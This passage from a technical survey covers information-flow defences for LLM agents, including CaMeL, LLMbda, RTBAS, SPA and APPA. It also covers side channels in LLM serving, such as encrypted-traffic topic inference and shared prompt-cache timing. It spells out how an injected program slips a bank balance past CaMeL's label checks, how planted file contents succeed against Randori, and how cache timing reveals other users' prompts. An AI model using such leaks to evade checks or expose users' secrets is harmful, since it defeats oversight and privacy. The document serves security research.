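The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged by hand not to be real successes. The checks stopped the attacks on both agents. Hiding data recovered part of the lost usefulness, about 8 percentage points on average and 16 with the stronger model o1. Many of the remaining failures in banking were on tasks that told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent.

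The zeros are less impressive than they look, because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted whenever any attack in AgentDojo used it. In practice, nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will use. The tested version also created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, and left out the restricted answer types.

AgentDojo has become a weaker test since then. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of the evaluation partly because current models resist AgentDojo's attacks without any defence.

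### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. This model reads the user's request and writes a program for the whole task, and a separate, isolated model reads any untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records before tool calls. Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to get past these checks.

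Suppose a malicious instruction tries to reveal whether a bank balance is above some threshold. A program that tests the balance and then sends an email fails, because the interpreter records that a secret led to the email. A longer program succeeds, using a trick that Fenton described in 1974:

```
tmp  := true
rich := true
if balance > threshold then tmp := false
if tmp then rich := false
if rich then send an email to the attacker
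```

| | Balance above threshold | Balance not above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| tmp | false, secret | true, public |
| rich | true, public | false, public |
| Email | sent | not sent |

When the balance is high, the interpreter labels `tmp` as secret because the assignment to it depended on the balance. The program then skips `rich := false`. The interpreter changes a variable's label only when the program assigns to it, so `rich` stays public even though it remains true only because the balance is high. The interpreter therefore treats the last test as involving no secret, and the email goes out.

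This breaks noninterference because the label on `rich` is based only on the run that happened, but `rich` reveals information through how its value differs between the two runs. The standard remedies are to check both branches before the program runs, as a type system does, or to have the interpreter stop any program that tries to change a public variable because of a secret. The interpreter would then stop the high-balance run at `tmp := false`, and the attacker would receive no email in either case. The balance could still affect whether the program finishes.

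The other leak uses that remaining difference, through the retry loop around CaMeL's interpreter. The loop has no labels and starts each new attempt as if no information had carried over from the last. A proof about single attempts would not cover this leak, because information passes between attempts through the loop, which the proof leaves out. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the problem, but Garby and colleagues note that this gives no formal guarantee.

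They also found that inserting untrusted text into a string made CaMeL treat the result as trusted. Its tracking rules have no formal definition apart from the Python code, which makes such mistakes hard to find. CaMeL's developers had named formalisation as an important next step.

### A language in which every agent satisfies the theorem

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that treats a conversation with a model as part of the program's state. The conversation has a label that combines the labels of everything the program has sent. Each reply gets that label, and so does anything computed by code in the reply.

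Two commands stop the label from becoming steadily more restrictive. `fork` saves the conversation, carries out a task, and then restores the conversation. `clear` empties the conversation. A program can fork a public conversation, clear the copy, and ask the model to summarize a confidential email in it. The summary is secret, but the main conversation stays public because neither the email nor the summary has entered it. Programmers can build FIDES's isolated queries this way without making them a fixed part of every agent.

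The language also closes the gap that the skipped assignment exposed in CaMeL. In one example, a program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, it then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for x. The interpreter stops the program when it tries to send the second message, because a secret may not affect whether a public conversation gets another message. Making the conversation secret at that point would not be enough, because when the secret is false, the program never sends the second message. The conversation would then stay public, and the answer would reveal the secret.

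The main theorem states that every LLMbda program satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, including programs that run code written by the model.

The proof constructs the third distribution that this definition requires, using a modified version of the language. The modified version skips a computation as soon as its label becomes secret and puts an empty value in its place. Because it never uses the secrets, it gives the same distribution whatever their values. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, so it gives every visible result at least as much probability.

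The theorem holds however the model behaves, even if an attacker controls it completely. It allows leaks through runs that fail to finish, including runs that a check stops. Suppose 2% of runs fail to finish with one secret and 4% with another. The statistical distance between the visible results is at most the average, 3%. For an observer who can also tell that a run has stopped, the bound is the larger figure, 4%. If both secrets are equally likely, such an observer can guess correctly from a single run at most 52% of the time. If the checks stop half of an agent's runs, the bound is 50%, which is almost no protection.

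Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter in Lean and checked their proofs in Lean, so their theorems apply to the program that runs the agents, not just to a description of it. The proofs don't cover the network request to the language model or the choice of labels for incoming data. Garby and colleagues also assume that each reply from the model depends only on the conversation the program sends. If the model provider remembered earlier conversations, a secret from one of them could appear in a reply that LLMbda labels as public.

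### The scheduling assistant under the theorem

If the calendar tool labels the reasons for busy slots as secret and the assistant puts the calendar in its prompt, the assistant's proposal is labeled secret too. As with a type system, the colleagues then don't receive the proposal, even if the model ignored the reasons.

Someone must first decide what the assistant may release. The calendar tool's developer could label the free/busy times separately, as information that colleagues may have. The assistant could then fork the conversation, clear the copy and ask for a slot using only those times. The theorem would guarantee that the reasons for the busy times don't affect the probability of offering each slot, apart from runs that fail to finish.

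The assistant could instead read the whole calendar and release only the slot it chooses. LLMbda has a command called `endorse` that marks untrusted data as trusted, and Garby and colleagues prove that using it never weakens the protection of secrets. They note that exchanging the two kinds of label in this construction would give a command for releasing secrets. If the program allowed 20 slots, each release could carry up to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, which the theorem would not protect. One bit is enough to reveal whether the busy slot is an interview, so the user would again have to rely on the model not to base its choice on why the user is busy.

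### Two successful attacks in 1,296 runs

Garby and colleagues tested whether LLMbda is practical by using it to write an agent, Randori, and running the agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori first writes a plan and tries it on a simulated bank, correcting mistakes until the plan works. It runs the plan on the benchmark's data only after this, so nothing it learns from that data can affect another attempt. The plan may endorse untrusted data where the task requires it.

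The evaluation covered every pairing of 16 tasks with nine attacks, each run three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2. The table compares the agents that used this model.

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
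| CaMeL, checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |

The totals for CaMeL's attacked runs are smaller because some runs did not finish. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan endorsed the file, and a forged bill gets the same label as a real one. Without endorsement, the checks block this attack, but the agent completes fewer tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, for example, the number of completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 of 48.

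Randori's advantage over CaMeL with checks is large, but it comes from only 16 different tasks, and Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. The checks also contribute less to the security results than the totals suggest. Garby and colleagues count 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs as roughly trivial, because the plan for the user's task would never include the action the attacker needs, and CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks even with its checks off.

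The benchmark also mainly tests resistance to injection. It counts an attack as successful if the agent follows the planted instructions. It doesn't rerun a task with a different balance to see whether the agent's messages change, so an agent could reveal the balance through its choice between two harmless messages and still get a perfect score. The evidence that LLMbda keeps secrets comes from the theorem.

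### What RTBAS, SPA and APPA guarantee

Other systems use similar labels but offer different kinds of assurance. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop labels from spreading further than necessary. Before each step, a screener estimates which parts of the history the model needs, and the software blanks out the rest. The output gets only the labels of the parts that remain. If those labels don't permit an action, RTBAS asks the user for confirmation.

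Blanking out text is safer than estimating afterwards whether it affected the reply, because the model can't use text it never receives. But the screener reads the secrets, so its choice of what to blank out can leak them. If it blanked out a public email only when the busy slot was an interview, the model's reply could reveal the interview and still be labeled public.

Zhong and colleagues tried two kinds of screener. One uses another language model, and the other uses a small network trained on attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output. In a preliminary study, 14% of the real dependencies for GPT-4o and 44% of those for Claude had scores below 0.2, as did most unrelated text. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped all targeted attacks and completed only 2% fewer tasks under attack. These results are evidence that the screeners work on that benchmark, but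 they don't establish noninterference.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) checks a whole plan before any of it runs. The planner writes the plan once, in a restricted language, without seeing any tool results. The checker then follows labels through every step. If a test depends on a secret, every step in both branches counts as depending on it, so the plan can't leak the secret by sending a public message from one branch. The trick with `tmp` and `rich` also fails, because a plan can't reassign a variable or use a value from inside a branch after the branch ends.

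SPA also keeps labels between requests. If an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay, the planner receives only a description of the stored invoice. The payment details are loaded with their original labels when the plan runs, and the check applies to them as it does to new data.

Girrens and Wang call a plan "IFC-safe" if every step satisfies the label rules. A program can check this from the plan's text, and the property resembles the condition in a security type system. Noninterference also requires a proof that any two runs of such a plan look alike. That proof has to account for failures, because SPA ends a request when a tool fails. If a secret can cause the failure, an observer may learn the secret from the absence of a later public action.

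On AgentDojo, the check reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mostly because the plans used untrusted results in actions that required trusted data. Successful attacks fell from four to none in 949 runs, so writing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all attacks.

APPA, from Kravchenko and colleagues, is designed to help an agent continue after a check blocks it. Before a tool call runs, APPA predicts the label the call would produce. The prediction matters when one tool both reads a confidential file and emails it, because the leak does not show in the label before the call. If APPA blocks a call, it lists possible remedies, such as getting approval for that exact call or removing the secrets with a trusted program. The agent can also read sensitive material in a temporary branch, similar to a fork in LLMbda.

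Kravchenko and colleagues prove that whenever a call releases information despite an unmet requirement, the log contains an approval for that exact call, and that the model cannot forge one. A single unapproved release in one run violates this guarantee, so it is a safety property and a monitor can enforce it exactly. They state that it is not general noninterference. It shows that someone with authority approved an exception, but not how much the message reveals.

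Branches can also leak information under APPA's rules, because they share a log of completed actions with the main conversation. Suppose a branch reads the calendar and saves a private reminder only if it finds an interview. If a later call in the main conversation requires such a reminder, APPA's decision to allow or block the call reveals whether the branch found an interview, even though the main conversation keeps its public label throughout.

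In tests with three models, APPA allowed no successful attacks in 1,320 runs and completed 64% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Two versions of FIDES allowed successful attacks in up to 35% of runs in the same tests. However, Kravchenko and colleagues configured those versions themselves, and their policies for FIDES left out several rules that one of the benchmarks tests, such as limits on the exact recipient and on the order of actions.

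## Leaks through timing, message size and shared hardware

The proof for FIDES leaves out side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing, and the proof for seL4 leaves out timing. This matters because a system can satisfy noninterference for one observer and violate it for another who sees more. Suppose the scheduling assistant searches the user's private notes whenever a busy slot is an interview, but always offers the same slot.

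| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the busy slot | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Private search | no | yes |
| Message to colleagues | slot 10 | slot 10 |
| Time until the message arrives | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |

A colleague who sees only the text learns nothing about the reason, but one who also knows how the assistant works and can time its response can tell the two runs apart. In general, if one observer's view can be worked out from another's, as the text can from the text plus its arrival time, then noninterference for the better-informed observer implies it for the other. The reverse can fail, so a proof for observers who see only the text doesn't cover those who can also measure when it arrives.

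Secure multi-execution would stop this leak if the low copy ran first, because it would then send its proposal before the high copy searched the notes. But the language model usually runs on a provider's servers, which have their own side channels.

### Constant-time execution

Cryptographers have long worked on this problem, because a program's running time can reveal its key. Running time is hard to reason about, since it depends on the processor and on whatever else the processor is doing. *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) therefore replaces it with a leakage model, which specifies what each step of a program reveals. In the simplest model, the program reveals which branch it takes. A stronger model adds the memory addresses it uses, because another program on the same machine may be able to infer them from the shared processor cache. Some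 models also include the size of the numbers in operations such as division, which can take longer for larger numbers.

Let leak(t) be everything that the steps of run t reveal. A program is constant-time if

```
for all finished runs t and t′,
    if t and t′ have the same public inputs and public outputs,
    then leak(t) = leak(t′)
```

Like observational determinism, constant-time execution is a 2-safety property. The name is slightly misleading, because a constant-time program may take longer on a longer public input.

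Almeida and colleagues give an example in which b is a secret bit:

```
Program 1:   if b then x := v1 else x := v2
Program 2:   x := b × v1 + (1 − b) × v2
```

Both programs compute the same x, but only the second is constant-time, because the first reveals b through its branch. If x is also secret, the first program still satisfies noninterference against an observer who sees only the final public values. A program that copies a secret into a public output is constant-time but violates noninterference. A program that must keep a key secret therefore needs both properties, except for what its outputs are allowed to reveal.

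The condition on public outputs allows harmless shortcuts. For example, a decryption routine in the NaCl library checks whether a message is authentic and stops early if it isn't. The result of the check depends on the secret key, but the routine reports that result anyway, so stopping early reveals nothing more.

Almeida and colleagues' verification tool, ct-verif, uses a form of self-composition. The two copies of a constant-time program have to take the same branches, so the tool can run them in step and check that they agree at each branch and memory access. For an implementation of the SHA-512 hash function with about 20,000 lines of translated code, the tool took 39 seconds to build the combined program and 4 seconds to verify it. It does not check operand sizes. It also analyses the code just before the compiler turns it into machine instructions, so that step could still introduce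 a leak.

A language model service is not constant-time. The model generates its reply one token at a time, so the total time depends on the length of the reply, which depends on the prompt. Many services also use shortcuts that produce predictable tokens faster.

### Topics inferred from encrypted traffic

Chat services usually stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but adds only a constant number of bytes to each message, so the size of the message still reveals the length of the text.

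McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much an observer can learn from this. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network, and can record encrypted traffic but not decrypt it. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering, using 100 phrasings of the question up to 100 times each, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes of the encrypted messages and the gaps between them. They held back a fifth of the phrasings for the final test.

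They scored each classifier by its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. They averaged this over all levels of recall, the share of target conversations the classifier finds. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models and 71% for Amazon's Nova Lite, the model that leaked least. Message sizes alone were enough for most models.

In real traffic, few conversations are about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target, a classifier could find a fifth of the targets for 17 models without any false alarms. This projection goes well beyond their data, as they partly acknowledge. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its false alarm rate could be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, it would raise two or three false alarms for every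 10,000 unrelated conversations, and only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. The experiment is strong evidence that the traffic depends on the topic, but weaker evidence that someone could monitor a whole population this way. The experiment used only single questions, though, and a long conversation might reveal more.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defences by October, while some other providers declined or did not answer. All the measurements predate these defences.

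### Shared prompt caches

Other customers of a service can also be observers. Before a model replies, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in the prompt. These depend only on the text up to that token, so a server can store them in a key-value cache and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that servers look up stored results by the tokens alone, regardless of which customer sent them. Reuse makes the first token of a reply arrive sooner, so a customer who sees it arrive unusually fast can infer that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

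In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for timing leaks from prompt caching (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They compared response times for prompts that shared a long beginning with an earlier prompt and for prompts that did not. They tried to reject the hypothesis that nothing one user sends affects the response times another user sees. This hypothesis is close to Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference, with the first user's requests as the commands to delete and response times as the second user's view.

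Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. A customer who timed the responses could distinguish cached from uncached prompts of 5,000 tokens with an average precision of about 0.8 in most cases, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Precision fell to the level of guessing as the shared text became short. They told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organisations.

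The audit shows that a customer can check a guess about somebody else's prompt. Extracting an unknown prompt is harder, and Gu and colleagues did not manage it. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and testing a guess caches it, which spoils any repeated measurement.

PROMPTPEEK, an attack by Wu and colleagues (2025), reconstructs another user's prompt one token at a time, according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025). *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) says the attack relies on a server that gives priority to the request with the longest cached beginning. The observer can then tell which request matched from the order in which replies arrive, without needing an accurate clock.

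### Delaying the fast reply

Sun and Xiao show that a provider cannot fully hide its use of a cache by delaying the reply until the time it would have taken without the cache. The server still finishes its work early, so it starts on the next request sooner. In one of their tests, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests waiting behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. A customer with requests in that queue can detect the saving from when those requests finish.

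They measured this leak on their own server while it replayed recorded traffic from Azure. Their measure is the probability that an attacker answers "cached" when the text is cached, minus the probability of that answer when it isn't. With the server at up to half its capacity, one attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Under the same load, the timing of the request that used the cache scored at most 0.19 for a text of 1,024 tokens, so testing that request alone would have made the leak look small.

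The attacker still needs a good guess to check. If one guess in 1,000 is in the cache, the measurements show only that at least 14% of positive results are correct. The leak also became less reliable on a busier server, because it deleted cached texts sooner to free memory.

Random delays can hide the difference, but they have to be long. To reduce the score to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to add an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to each response, or 9 to 16 times as much time as the cache had saved.

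They also prove a general limit. Any benefit that a customer notices from text other people have sent reveals that those people sent it. When the permitted leakage is ε, the benefit from text written by k other customers is at most on the order of kε. At zero leakage, customers gain nothing from sharing, and only the provider can keep the savings.

Zero leakage is possible on a single server under strict assumptions. The provider simulates a second scheduler that never reuses one customer's text for another, and releases each reply when the simulated scheduler would have. This resembles the low copy in secure multi-execution, because the simulation determines what customers observe without using the secret. But the provider knows only approximately how long the work skipped through reuse would have taken, so on a fully loaded server it has to lengthen every step that might contain a cache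 hit.

### Computing requests together

Servers process requests from several customers in one batch, because the hardware is much faster that way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this allows one customer's request to change another's result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters:

```
(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
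0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1
```

The programs that do a model's arithmetic, called kernels, split long sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. A tiny difference in rounding can change which token is most probable, and the rest of the output may then differ.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero, so that random sampling played no part. The 1,000 replies included 80 different versions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

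Deleting one customer's request can therefore change what another customer reads, which violates Goguen and Meseguer's definition. As with the shared file counter, the change depends on how busy the server was, not on what the first customer wrote. An observer would learn very little from it and could probably measure the load better by timing the server's responses.

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, they increased the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that such kernels impose a fixed overhead even when only some requests need reproducible results.

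The kernels stop batch size from changing the numbers, but it still affects response times. Differences in hardware can also still change the numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number and type of processors, along with the batch size, altered one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its replies by up to 9,000 tokens. If a busy provider sends some requests to a different type of machine, other customers' requests can still affect the reply.

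Cached results may also differ numerically. Gu and colleagues found that when an OpenAI model that converts text into lists of numbers used the cache, the numbers it returned differed by about 0.0001 or less. Hiding the timing would not have hidden these differences. Batch-invariant kernels would help if the order of additions caused them, but Gu and colleagues suspect that the provider stored the cached numbers less precisely.

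These kernels also do not stop leaks of secrets in a customer's own prompt. An assistant that offers slot 11 because of an interview will still offer it. But the kernels make such a leak easier to test for, because at temperature zero on fixed hardware and software, a change in batch size can no longer make two replies differ.

### What equal observations cost

These defences are all meant to make what the observer sees the same whatever the secret is, but most only make the difference harder to detect.

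| Defence | What it makes equal | What can still differ | Measured effect or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of messages | nothing exactly | average sizes, timing | classifier score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | nothing exactly | size and timing of each group | score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% |
| Adding dummy messages | nothing exactly | overall pattern of sizes and times | score fell from 98.1% to 93.3%, with two to three times the traffic |
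| Fixed size and fixed rate | message sizes and intervals | total length of the reply | not measured in *Whisper Leak* |
| Separate caches | effect of other customers' cached text | queues, batches, network traffic | up to 2.66 times the throughput with selective sharing instead |
| Batch-invariant kernels | effect of batch size on the text | timing | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| Separate machines | effects of shared caches, queues and batches | network traffic | depends on how much each machine stands idle |

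The first three rows come from McDonald and Bar Or, who used versions of GPT-4o mini because it was especially hard to protect. Sending tokens in groups of five worked much better for most other models they tested. They think random padding probably removes the practical risk from current methods, although a score of 92.9% is still high.

Random padding becomes less effective over a long reply. Suppose tokens average four characters in replies on one topic and five in replies on another, and the service adds between 0 and 31 random characters to each token. The padding hides the difference well for a single token. Over 400 tokens, however, the expected totals differ by 400 characters, while the padding gives each total a standard deviation of only about 185.

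Sending messages of equal size at equal intervals avoids this problem, because there is no average to estimate. The service must choose a rate that the model can always keep up with, and it must send dummy text after a short reply to hide when the reply ended from the observer. If every reply is padded to 1,000 tokens, a ten-token answer uses a hundred times the necessary bandwidth. McDonald and Bar Or prefer dummy messages because a fixed rate would slow the delivery of tokens to users.

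Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit of caching is lost when each user has a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep many of the benefits, because different users are unlikely to send prompts with long identical beginnings. *CachePrune* (2026) says that separation removes most of the gain. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) presents a system that shares cache entries only for text it classifies as harmless, with up to 2.66 times the throughput of systems that isolate caches. The loss probably depends on the service. People who ask about their own documents have little text in common, while users of the same application may all send the same long instructions. If those instructions are public, the provider can share their cache entries without revealing anyone's secrets.

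Giving each account its own cache can still mix different clients' prompts, because Sun and Xiao found that some resellers forward requests from many clients through one account. They recommend that whichever company knows which requests belong to which client share that information with the model provider.

Using separate machines removes the shared queue and batches as well as the shared cache, but it also removes the savings from sharing. A customer who needs a machine 5% of the time would pay for 20 times as much machine time as he uses. The machine's replies also still travel over the network, where an observer can record their sizes and timing.

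### Why permission checks miss these leaks

A permission check on a tool call examines the tool's name, its arguments and perhaps their labels. In runs A and B, the assistant sends colleagues the same message through the same tool, so a check on that call has no basis for treating the runs differently. The check allows the search in run B because the user lets the assistant read his notes and the search sends nothing to anyone. The information leaks through the three-second delay, which the check does not examine because it is not an argument of either call.

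The other leaks happen outside the agent's program. The provider's server looks up cached text, batches requests and splits replies into messages without any tool call. Another customer's request never enters the agent's history, so the agent's software has no label for it.

An access check inside the server can help prevent leaks through caches. *Systematization of Knowledge* recommends that every request carry a token identifying the customer, and that each internal component, including the cache, check it before returning data. This in effect separates the cache by customer. But the check can't prevent a leak through the queue, because every customer is entitled to wait in it. Nor can it stop the observer in *Whisper Leak*, who makes no request that the provider could refuse and only records messages that the network has to deliver.
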